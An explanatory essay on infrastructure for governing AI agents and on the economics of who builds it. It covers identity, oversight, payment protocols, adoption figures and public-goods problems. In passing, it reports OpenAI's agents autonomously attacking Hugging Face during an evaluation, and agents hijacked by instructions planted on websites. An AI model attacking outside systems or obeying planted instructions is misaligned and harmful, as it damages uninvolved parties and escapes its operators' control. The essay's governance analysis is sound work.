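# Who builds tooling for governing AI agents when it has no market return

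## What tools do AI agents need, and which of them are for governing agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in open-ended settings with limited supervision. An agent asked to book a flight makes the booking itself and has to work out much of what the user left unsaid, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Because agents act on other people's websites, accounts and stock, their makers can't settle everything alone. A shop wants to know who sent an agent and how much it may spend, and someone has to be able to stop the agent and answer for its mistakes. Companies and researchers are building shared technical systems for these purposes. Some of these systems bring in sales for their builders, but others mainly protect people who never bought the agent, so it is unclear who would pay to build them.

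The general name for such systems is agent infrastructure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. A protocol is an agreed set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Alan Chan, the lead author, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

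The definition covers only tools outside the agent. Developers can also change the agent itself, by training it differently, filtering its training data or rewriting its standing instructions. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions and compare the two approaches with road safety. Changing the agent is like training drivers, while building infrastructure is like adding traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which affect every driver, including the badly trained ones. Roads need both, and agents probably do too. GovAI's abstract of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives a case that training cannot solve, in which a user tells an agent to do something illegal. However well the developer trained the model, training cannot assure the other party that a human will answer for the act. The definition excludes the memory systems and cloud computing that an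 agent needs to run. It also excludes laws, though infrastructure may help courts and regulators apply them.

### The catalogue of tools

Chan and colleagues list nine kinds of tool, sorted by function, and say the list is incomplete. The first function is attribution, which means connecting actions and information to particular agents or people.

Identity binding links an agent, or one of its actions, to a legally accountable person or organisation. Somebody authenticates the person or organisation, then attaches that identity to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when a court has grounds to ask, as internet providers do with subscriber details in criminal investigations. Legal responsibility often depends on such a link. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that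 they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, but a customer can invoke that rule only after finding out which business used the agent.

Certification attaches checkable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can reach or how it handles confidential data, and the issuer can revoke them. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. Research from 2009 found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

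An agent ID is an identifier for a running agent, linked to information about it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The ID has to point to an instance, meaning one running copy with its own user and history, because two people may use the same model and an attacker may have hijacked only one of the copies. Anyone can copy a string of characters, so the recipient needs to know that nobody altered the ID on the way, that its stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent asking for service. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two. For the third, the paper points to existing standards that tie a record of origin to a piece of content. Even with these checks, the recipient has to trust the ID's author.

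The next four tools shape interactions. An agent channel gives agents a separate route into a digital service, so the operator can slow or close that route without cutting off human customers. An oversight layer combines a monitor, which detects when an agent needs intervention, with an interface that lets a person or a trusted program reject an action or supply missing information. Inter-agent communication covers the rules for messages between agents, as well as the systems that address and deliver those messages. Commitment devices make promises enforceable. *TessPay* (2026), for example, describes a payment system that locks the buyer's money on terms the buyer has approved and releases it only on cryptographic proof that the seller has done what was agreed.

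The last two deal with problems after they occur. Incident reporting means collecting, analysing and responding to reports of events in which agents caused or could have caused harm. The company running an agent may not see the damage, for example when its agent passes a malicious instruction to another company's agent and the effects appear on that company's systems. Rollback means voiding or undoing an action, as a bank does with a fraudulent transfer. Some harms, such as physical injuries, cannot be undone, and Chan and colleagues add that an easy undo may make developers and users less careful.

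Parts of this catalogue date from early 2024, when *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The aim was to let governments and the public learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and need not store any data. It could pause an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Activity logs keep a record that helps people investigate afterwards. Because logs store data, business customers may refuse them but accept monitoring. The paper warns that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, a record of agents' activity is close to a record of their users' lives, and governments or companies could abuse it for surveillance.

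The 2025 catalogue has no separate heading for logging, though it seems hard to investigate an incident without logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies execution logs and IDs for individual instances as foundational controls.

### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

An ordinary purchase shows where these tools act. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling the obligations that agents take on, a person authorises an agent to spend up to $60 on a charger from a set of approved merchants, and the agent finds one for $45. The purchase runs on a Mastercard credential. Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, works similarly, and its specification sets out each check.

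An AP2 purchase begins with steps that protect the buyer. The agent drafts the limits of its permission, and a "trusted surface" shows them to the person and collects a signature. This surface is a screen that must run on ordinary predictable code with no language model in it, because AP2's designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker. The signed limits form a mandate, which contains the agent's cryptographic key to tie the permission to that agent. The designers recommend that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

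Then the agent has to find a seller. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), which follows the purchase of a laptop, points out that without a trustworthy directory the agent may deal with a fraudster. Identity tools serve the seller too, who has the same worry about the agent. In the paper's example, the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent verify each other before anyone checks the stock.

At checkout, the merchant signs its offer and the agent signs the final order. The merchant checks the order against every limit it has received from the buyer's mandate, and whoever holds the buyer's card details makes a similar check before releasing anything that can be used to pay. The agent may reuse the mandate for another order only after receiving a rejection of the first. An oversight layer could add another check. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note on US rules, recommends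 that platforms pause and ask the user when the merchant or the amount is unusual, which protects the buyer from a bad purchase and the platform from a later claim. Once the payment goes through, the parties receive signed receipts.

Suppose now that the charger arrives and does not fit the buyer's laptop. The price was under the ceiling and the merchant was on the list, but those checks established only that the agent was allowed to pay. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, notes more generally that mandates are strong evidence of the facts in them but do not show that the cart matched what the person asked for.

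In the United States, the outcome depends on how the buyer paid. With a debit card, according to Goodwin, the law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent the account credentials authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Credit card rules leave more room, because a cardholder can contest goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that if a cardholder denies authorising the purchase, the card issuer can pass the cost to the merchant through a chargeback, a forced reversal of the payment, unless the merchant can produce sufficient evidence of authorisation. The mandate that protected the buyer may therefore also protect the merchant, as evidence of authorisation. AP2 specifies how to verify these records in a dispute but leaves others to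 resolve it.

A refund to the buyer is a rollback. If the agent chose badly because someone had planted a false instruction on a web page, there is also an incident to report. The report would help future buyers and the developers of other agents with the same weakness, though it would do little for this buyer or merchant.

### Transaction tools and governance tools

Transaction tools are agent infrastructure for paying, communicating, finding services and making agreements. Governance tools are agent infrastructure for identifying, monitoring, restricting, stopping or correcting agents, and for learning from their failures. These terms classify uses better than they classify tools, because most of the nine entries in the catalogue have some use of each kind. The examples below, nearly all from Chan and colleagues, show this overlap.

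| Tool | Use in transactions | Use in governing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Assures a seller that someone will answer for the order | Leads an investigator to the person behind a scam |
| Certification | Helps a buyer's agent choose whom to deal with | Warns others away from agents that lack safeguards |
| Agent IDs | Present an agent's credentials to a new counterparty | Trace sub-agents back to the agent that created them |
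| Agent channels | Offer simpler interfaces and faster service | Allow a shutdown of agent traffic while a malicious program spreads |
| Oversight layers | Bring in a person when the agent is stuck | Block an unsafe or unauthorised action |
| Communication | Supports negotiation and joint projects | Carries warnings about security flaws |
| Commitment devices | Hold payment in escrow | Bind rivals to avoid a risky activity as long as the others do |
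| Incident reporting | Helps a company improve its product | Alerts regulators and developers to harms they had not foreseen |
| Rollbacks | Make possible a sale that either side can reverse on agreed grounds | Limit the damage from a hijacked agent |

Identity is the clearest case of a tool with both uses. In the charger purchase, it helps a sale go through. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) illustrates its other use with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, which OpenAI's agents had carried out during an evaluation. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity on its own side. Until the two companies connected their investigations, Hugging Face did not know whom to contact, because the attack traffic offered no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The paper notes that stopping a harmful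 action is a different task from finding the deployment behind it, and concedes that human attackers are just as hard to trace.

A tool can do everything that trade requires and still be inadequate for governing agents. A shop can refuse an agent that has no ID, but the victim of an attack has to deal with an agent that never asked for access. An ID that shops accept at checkout would therefore not necessarily have helped Hugging Face.

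Governance tools also differ in whom they protect. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, separates infrastructure that helps users control their own agents from infrastructure that manages systemic risks. User-control tools, such as revocable permissions, action previews and undo functions, protect the person or firm that runs the agent. Systemic-risk tools benefit many firms or the public. Chan imagines several businesses that manage their inventory with an agent from the same AI company. An attacker hijacks all of these agents by planting one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Each business might see only an odd order, but a system that pooled anonymised data from all of them could detect the pattern. An emergency circuit breaker could then restrict the agents temporarily, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply.

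### Some economic terms

Whether a company builds a tool depends largely on the tool's market return, the revenue or added sales the company can capture from it. Five other terms from economics describe how a valuable tool can have a low or high market return.

- A public good is something that one person's use does not use up and from which non-payers cannot easily be excluded. A published warning about a new way of hijacking agents is one.
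- An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction, as when a hijacked shopping agent floods an uninvolved website with traffic.
- Free riding means benefiting from a shared tool while leaving others to pay for it. A retailer free rides if it reads a shared incident database and never contributes money or reports.
- A complement is a product that raises demand for another product, so that its maker may gain by giving it away. A free payment protocol is a complement to the shopping agent that uses it.
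- A network effect is the rise in a tool's value to each user as more others adopt it. An agent that speaks a protocol nobody else uses has no one to talk to.

Whether a tool is a public good depends on the particular version. An undo button inside one company's product is a private good, since the company can restrict it to paying customers, while a public registry of agent IDs is much closer to a public good. Tools also differ in how many adopters they need to be useful. Chan and colleagues observe that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful to the first firm that installs them, whereas an agent ID does nothing until other parties can recognise it.

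## Why do companies build and give away the tools agents use to pay, communicate and trade?

An agent protocol is worth little to its sponsor until other companies adopt it, and charging for it would put many of them off. Anthropic, Google, Coinbase, OpenAI and Stripe have therefore published transaction tools that anyone may use for free. They can earn money from the AI models, subscriptions and payment services that the tools help to sell. Giving tools away has worked very well for connecting agents to software, but results in shopping are poor so far, largely because many retailers do not want an AI company to come between them and their customers.

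### What the main tools do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, connects agents to other software. A company that wants agents to use its calendar or sales database runs an MCP server, a program that presents the available data and functions in a standard format, as TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* explains. The agent's software sends its requests in the same format. Connecting n AI models to m services individually takes n × m connections. With a common format, each model and each service needs a single adapter, so the total falls towards n + m, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an explainer from the Japanese technology outlet @IT. For ten models and a thousand services, developers write 1,010 adapters instead of 10,000 connections.

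Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another, even one built by a different company. According to the technology blog AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition*, Google gave the specification to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, in June 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation, where a body called the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it.

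The payment protocol x402 lets programs pay each other. It is named after 402, a code the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s to mean "payment required". *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes how a payment works. When a program requests something from a server, the server replies with the code and a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and covers the ledger's transaction fee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, developed x402, and it has operated since May 2025, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

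Several of these tools are for shopping. OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October, and by November Mastercard had opened Agent Pay to every card issuer in the United States, as Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура* reported. Google presented a second protocol of its own in 2026, according to the Polish news report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*.

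| Scheme | Builder | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google | Proves that a user authorised an agent's purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Connects an AI assistant to merchants' products and checkouts |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google | Gives agents, shops and payment firms one format for dealing with each other |
| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and Tempo | Lets programs pay for services such as computing |
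| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | Uses signatures to distinguish shopping agents from malicious bots |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Replaces card details with a token and verifies that the buyer authorised the agent |

### How much agents use them

There is little doubt that agents use MCP heavily. Anthropic says that developers download its software kits more than 700 million times a month, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*. More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project, according to its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. These figures are better evidence that developers are ready to use MCP than that agents are using it, and automated systems can inflate the download count by fetching the same kit each time they rebuild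 a program. Tool calls are a better measure of use, because each is a request from a model to a connected service. By early 2026 Claude was making over 1.2 billion a month through MCP-compatible connections, according to @IT's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that ChatGPT users' tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times the January level, though that multiple may owe a lot to a low starting point.

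The evidence for A2A is thinner. More than 150 organisations backed it by April 2026, according to AI Central, but that figure does not show how many tasks their agents exchange.

The card schemes' capacity for agent payments is far ahead of actual purchases. Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off* reported that in December 2025 Visa had more than 100 partners and had completed "hundreds" of controlled transactions. Visa predicted then that millions of people would be buying through agents by the 2026 holiday season. In November 2026 it announced that more than 140 merchants, payment firms and other businesses had joined its programme for testing agent payments, alongside more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets. These totals don't measure how many purchases agents have made. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said on the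 company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that volumes were rising every week but were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

Outsiders can measure x402 payments because they appear on public ledgers. Hodge, writing for TRM Labs, which sells compliance tools, counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments between May 2025 and September 2026. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers cut the dollar total by about half. The news site Forkast reports that the data firm Artemis Analytics considers about half of x402 transactions artificial.

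The remaining $25.6 million came from agents and from ordinary scripts, which leave identical records. Hodge's loose test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller. Over sixteen months, roughly $1.9 million (7.5% of the money) passed the loose test and $150,000 (0.6%) passed the strict one. The true share could be higher, because an agent that keeps buying one service at one price looks like a script.

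Retail sales are larger but still small. The research firm eMarketer estimates that agents will handle $1.44 billion of US online retail purchases from start to finish in 2026, rising to $1.76 billion in 2028, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

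### A payment through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and launched it on 13 November 2026. It is initially available to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, for purchases by OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. OpenAI calls it the first wallet that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

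The user adds a card once and later asks a dot to buy something. Before the purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, which bills the real card without revealing its number to the shop or the dot.

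The merchant has to establish that the visitor is a legitimate agent and that the payment is good. To help merchants identify legitimate agents, OpenAI asks them to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The payment goes through the normal checkout, where the banks, the card network and any fraud software assess it like other card payments. A retailer that has spent years blocking automated checkouts now has to let some through, and its fraud software may still refuse a legitimate order. OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies and three payment providers to reduce these refusals.

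OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, so its return comes from the subscription, which the wallet makes more attractive. The merchant presumably pays its usual card fees, which its payment provider, the buyer's bank and the card network share.

### Why a free protocol can pay its sponsor

Economists would call a protocol such as MCP a complement to the AI models that use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common format costs $5 million a year to write and maintain, and that it adds $200 million a year to the combined profits of all the companies selling AI assistants. A sponsor with a tenth of that market gains $20 million, four times its outlay. Its rivals collect the other $180 million and pay nothing, but the sponsor still comes out ahead. More generally, sponsorship pays when

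s × V > C

where V is the profit that the format adds across the market, s is the sponsor's share of that profit and C is the cost. Free riding does not prevent such a project as long as one company's share covers the whole cost.

Charging a fee could easily leave the sponsor worse off, because V depends on how many companies use the same format. If the fee leads two large rivals to create a format of their own, the services that agents connect to have to support both formats or choose one, and the sponsor loses more in sales of its main product than it collects in fees.

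MCP fits this account closely. More than 10,000 MCP connectors are available for Claude, according to Faisal, and each lets Claude do something more for customers. Anthropic also benefits when rivals adopt MCP, because an MCP server that a company builds to reach ChatGPT's users also works with Claude. Outside contributors share the work of maintaining the protocol. Handing it to a foundation probably also reassured competitors that Anthropic would not change the terms once they depended on it.

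This is an inference from how Anthropic makes its money. Payment companies have a more direct motive because they charge for processing. A merchant that already uses Stripe could accept payments through ACP with as little as one line of code, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), though the protocol also works with other processors. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) predicted that OpenAI's use of ACP would give Stripe's standard a big boost. Much of x402's traffic runs on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. When Google began using UCP to offer purchases inside its Gemini app in Canada in November 2026, customers paid with Google Pay. Mastercard told investors that agents create "room for pricing" in its token business.

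Influence over the format can be worth more than the early fees. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* argues that the card networks stand to gain most from controlling the layer that issues tokens, which combines identity, authorisation and payment credentials before an agent can buy anything. An AI company that controls the shopping interface can influence how merchants are ranked. When OpenAI launched its checkout in ChatGPT, it said that participating products would get no preference in search results. But it listed whether a merchant had enabled the checkout as one factor in ranking merchants that sell the same product. A retailer could reasonably have seen that as a reason to join.

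Companies also build these tools because a rival's format might bypass them. Visa's figures for x402, which exclude test and artificial activity, imply an average payment of about 14 cents. Visa points out that fixed card fees make such small sales uneconomic, so if agents come to make many of them, the business will go to other systems. Visa contributed to MPP, which can settle payments on a blockchain or in ordinary money, and it now argues that cards and blockchain payments will coexist. Mastercard is resisting a different threat, one-time virtual card numbers. It refuses to support them as a solution for agents and wants full tokenisation through Agent Pay or an equivalent. Meta's personal agent, Muse, pays with these one-time cards, which a Stripe service generates.

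### Where adoption lagged and formats competed

Giving ACP away was not enough to make it spread quickly. OpenAI launched it with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy from merchants without leaving ChatGPT, and merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale. Etsy's US sellers took part from the first day, and OpenAI said over a million Shopify merchants would follow soon. By March 2026, only a dozen Shopify merchants were live according to The Information, or about 30 according to Shopify. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* gives both counts.

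Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that retailers were disappointed. Etsy did not see many sales. Walmart shoppers using Instant Checkout bought at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to its website. A Walmart executive said customers feared that buying items one at a time would bring them five separate boxes, and that they already had other things in their Walmart carts. Retailers also wanted loyalty schemes, promotions and a way to show customers other goods. One adviser asked why a retailer would give someone else control of its customers and become a seller of commodities.

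In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the first version had been too inflexible, and it let merchants use their own checkouts. Although the fee largely disappeared, OpenAI kept ACP and extended it to carry product listings and promotions so that ChatGPT could give better shopping advice. This is what one would expect if ACP's main value to OpenAI was in making ChatGPT more useful.

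Google's UCP competes with ACP for the same merchants. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* reports that Gap's chief technology officer said UCP gave merchants more control over the shopping experience. Stripe helped write ACP but will also support UCP. That makes sense because a payment processor can earn its fee whichever format a merchant chooses. OpenAI and Google each have more to lose if merchants settle on the other's format.

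Some companies block agents. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would stop them from booking tickets, and JPMorgan blocks them too, although its payments arm has joined Visa's test programme. Amazon blocked purchases by Muse in September 2026, citing privacy and security and telling users that the unauthorised agent violated its terms. It also has commercial reasons. It steers customers towards its own assistant, Alexa, and it earned $20 billion from advertising services in the third quarter of 2026, partly from paid placements in search results that a customer who shops through an agent may never see. Yet Amazon also supports agent protocols where they help it sell computing. Its cloud business is a member of both the foundation that hosts MCP and the A2A project, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol*.

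A sponsor's profit explains why it gives away a protocol, but other companies need a reason to adopt it. A software firm that sets up an MCP server usually keeps its customers and gives them another way to use what they already pay for. A retailer that hands over its checkout may save the customer some effort, but it risks losing advertising, impulse purchases and the customer's loyalty.

### Which safeguards come with payment, and where they stop

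Payment tools come with safeguards because buyers and sellers would refuse to use tools without them. In a Visa survey of September 2026, only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them. A survey by Okta, which sells identity software, found that 31% of respondents were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without checking it. Requiring approval before each payment addresses this distrust. ACP's tokens limit the damage a bad agent can do, since each works only for an amount and a merchant that the user has approved. Signed authorisations, like AP2's mandates, also protect the seller in a dispute.

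OpenAI expects users to hand over more of the task over time, setting limits on spending, categories or periods instead of checking each purchase. Walmart announced a similar system in October 2026. Each agent would have its own profile on the customer's account, so its purchases would be visible separately. Customers would approve every order by default but could let an agent spend up to a limit, for example $50 or $200. Walmart also forbids agents to change payment methods and says it will block agents that break its rules. Walmart has an ordinary commercial reason to provide these governance tools, since it already sells through ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse.

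Business customers have a similar effect on MCP. Its July 2026 revision aligned the protocol more closely with OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which are established systems for logging in and granting limited access. Nate Barbettini, who contributes to MCP and works for a company that sells access controls for it, told TechTarget that bug reports from a large deployment had shown that the rules needed to be clearer.

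None of this ensures that the agent buys the right thing, as with the charger that did not fit the buyer's laptop. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who mentions only some of the requirements. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs (about 23% of all runs) still ended in a purchase. In these cases, either the product did not fit the customer's needs or the model had not asked enough to know. Visa sells products for agent shopping and has an interest in publicising the problem, but the result also shows the limits of its own tools. A user who reviews each order might notice such a mistake, but would no longer have that chance after the planned move to spending limits.

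Small payments between programs have even less protection. With x402, the agent signs the payment and the facilitator settles it, with no person reviewing it in between. Hodge says controls designed for people miss these payments because each one falls below the usual value thresholds, while their number exceeds the usual limits on frequency. Owners can declare in public registries which agents are theirs, but few do, and nobody verifies the claims. If something goes wrong, Visa says, it is unclear whether the user, the AI platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be held responsible, and there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

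All these safeguards protect the parties to a payment. If an agent harms someone who isn't part of a payment, that person gets no refund and has no card company to complain to. MCP and A2A do little for that person either. AI Central notes that both came without certification or governance obligations, which helped them spread. A company can adopt either protocol without registering its agents, keeping a record of what they do or telling anyone when one causes damage.

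## Why do some governance tools find no buyer?

People choose an agent mainly for what it does for them. A business will pay for an inventory agent that stays within its permissions, but it has little reason to pay more for one that makes a failure across many companies less likely. Chan bases his account of who will provide agent infrastructure on this difference. He expected companies to build transaction tools without much help. This was partly a forecast, since his essay is dated 1 July 2025 in GovAI's list of posts, about three months before OpenAI and Stripe released ACP, and it has held up well.

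Chan expects companies to build user-control tools because the customers who benefit from them also pay for them. His examples include monitors that warn a user when the agent seems to have misread an instruction.

Tools that help agents deal with websites and with each other have several willing builders. A review site such as Yelp loses readers if agents fill it with fake reviews, so it might require proof of a real identity behind each one. It also wants to admit agents that bring in customers. Companies that sell protection against bots have a reason to adapt it to agents, and agent developers want their products to be able to get through. Chan finds only one case where such tools clearly need a government. If a business wants its agent to show suppliers an official ID, the state has to give the suppliers a way to check that the ID is genuine.

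Systemic-risk tools lack a customer of this kind. In the inventory example, an attacker could hijack many businesses' agents with one malicious instruction, but each business compares agents on price and accuracy. Its own subscription hardly changes the chance of an attack on all of them, and if it paid for pooled monitoring, most of the benefit would go to the others. Chan concludes that companies have weaker incentives to provide such tools, and for now he advises governments to monitor the gap rather than intervene heavily.

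This argument is based on incentives, without data on what companies spend. Chan acknowledges that he assumes companies respond more or less rationally, and that inertia at large platforms could delay even profitable tools. Companies may also build a tool badly, for example by setting the default spending limit too high or hiding the undo button for some actions. Users may not notice poor security, or may prefer a product that is easier to use. However, private companies championed HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a website and its visitors. Demand for security also tends to rise after well-publicised failures, so buyers may reward it only after someone has been harmed.

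### Ten firms and a tool that costs 10

A tool can lack a buyer for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose ten firms run agents and a governance tool costs 10 units of currency a year. The table gives four invented cases.

| Case | Gain to each firm | Gain to outsiders | Total gain | Do the firms build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole builder | 15 to one firm | 0 | 15 | Yes, one firm pays for it alone |
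| Free riding | 3 | 0 | 30 | Only if enough of them commit to pay |
| All must join | 3, but only if all ten join | 0 | 30 or nothing | Only if each expects the other nine to join |
| Outside benefit | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | No, even if they act as one |

A builder that pays 10 and gains 15 on its own can go ahead regardless of what the others do. A company is in this position when its market share is large enough to cover the whole cost of a free protocol. The same is usually true of a company adding oversight layers and rollbacks to its own product, since these need no other adopters. Such tools need no outside money, although somebody may have to check that the builder has made them properly.

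If a tool costs 10 to build and is worth 3 to each of ten firms, no firm will build it alone, because it would lose 7. If all ten split the cost, each pays 1 and comes out 2 ahead. But a firm that stops paying while the other nine continue still gets the full 3, and the nine now pay 1.11 each. Every firm can work this out, so they may never build the tool.

Free riding makes such a project difficult but not impossible. Four firms could pay 2.5 each and still gain 0.5 each, whereas three would have to pay 3.33 each and would lose money. In a group of exactly four, each firm has a reason to stay, because if one leaves, the other three will stop paying too. It is hard to settle which four will pay, since each firm would rather be one of the six that pay nothing.

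An assurance contract avoids this problem by making each firm's promise to pay depend on the others' promises. The fundraising site Kickstarter works in a similar way, collecting money for a project only once pledges reach a target. If the contract takes effect only when all ten firms sign, a firm that refuses gives up its own gain of 2. But this deters a firm from refusing only if it believes the other nine would abandon a tool that would still earn them 1.89 each. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents with money to spend could one day fund public goods through such contracts.

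Shared monitoring and warnings about new attacks fit the free-riding case best. No company can do this work well alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's developer does not see how others deploy it, a company that deploys agents sees only its own agents, and regulators see neither in enough detail.

The AI industry already has one arrangement for pooling such information, which Chan cites as evidence that companies can provide some systemic-risk tools themselves. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). The vulnerabilities include ways to bypass a model's safeguards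 and poison its training data, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

The group's small size probably helps. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee that the group had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With only six members, each firm has some chance of noticing that another contributes little, and firms outside cannot free ride on warnings they never receive. But a warning takes almost no effort to pass on, so keeping it inside the group wastes much of its value. The list does not include xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked. Chan adds that concerns about competition may lead companies to share less than is needed to avoid a crisis.

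When all ten firms must join, no firm can free ride, because staying out would cut its own gain from 3 to 0. If a firm expects the other nine to join, it comes out 2 ahead by joining. If it expects even one of them to stay out, joining would mean paying 1 for no benefit, so ten willing firms may all wait for each other. A public commitment with a common deadline could be enough to get them started.

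The problem is harder when one firm gains only 0.6 from the tool, perhaps because it runs few agents. Its share of the cost is 1, so it refuses to pay, and the other nine firms lose 2 each. They could cover the 0.4 difference for less than 0.05 each, but then other firms would have a reason to pretend that they also gain little. A rule that requires every firm to join avoids this bargaining.

Emergency circuit breakers are close to the case where everyone must join. If nine exchanges suspend trading by agents and the tenth does not, the agents can trade on the tenth. That exchange gains business by staying open, so it has a stronger reason to refuse than the reluctant firm in the example does.

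Most shared tools need many adopters, but not every possible one. For example, an agent ID might cost each firm 1 and earn it one third for every other firm that recognises the ID, so that each firm again earns 3 when all ten have joined. A firm loses money if fewer than three others use the ID and makes money if more than three do. Once four firms use it, every further firm gains by joining, and one firm's refusal cannot make the ID fail. The task is then to get the first four to join together, for example by subsidising them or by having a large platform refuse agents without an ID.

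Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe the lack of buyers as a bootstrapping problem. Companies find early adoption unattractive unless an authority coordinates them, and network effects don't develop without early adopters. Relying on an authority is also risky, because whoever operates the registry of IDs may control who can enter the market.

Internet routing shows how long adoption can take. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and any network can make a false claim. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt a version of the protocol that makes these claims verifiable. They use this example to warn that the first widely used agent protocols may be hard to replace, since a company that leaves a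 common protocol loses traffic immediately but benefits from the better one only after enough others have switched.

The outside-benefit case is different because the firms together gain only 5 from a tool that costs 10. They would refuse it even if they trusted each other completely, although its total benefits exceed its cost by 15. Examples include tools that trace agents on behalf of people who never dealt with those agents, and incident reports that mainly help regulators and potential victims. Such a tool would be built only if someone outside the industry paid a little over half the cost, or if the law required the tool or made the firms pay for the damage.

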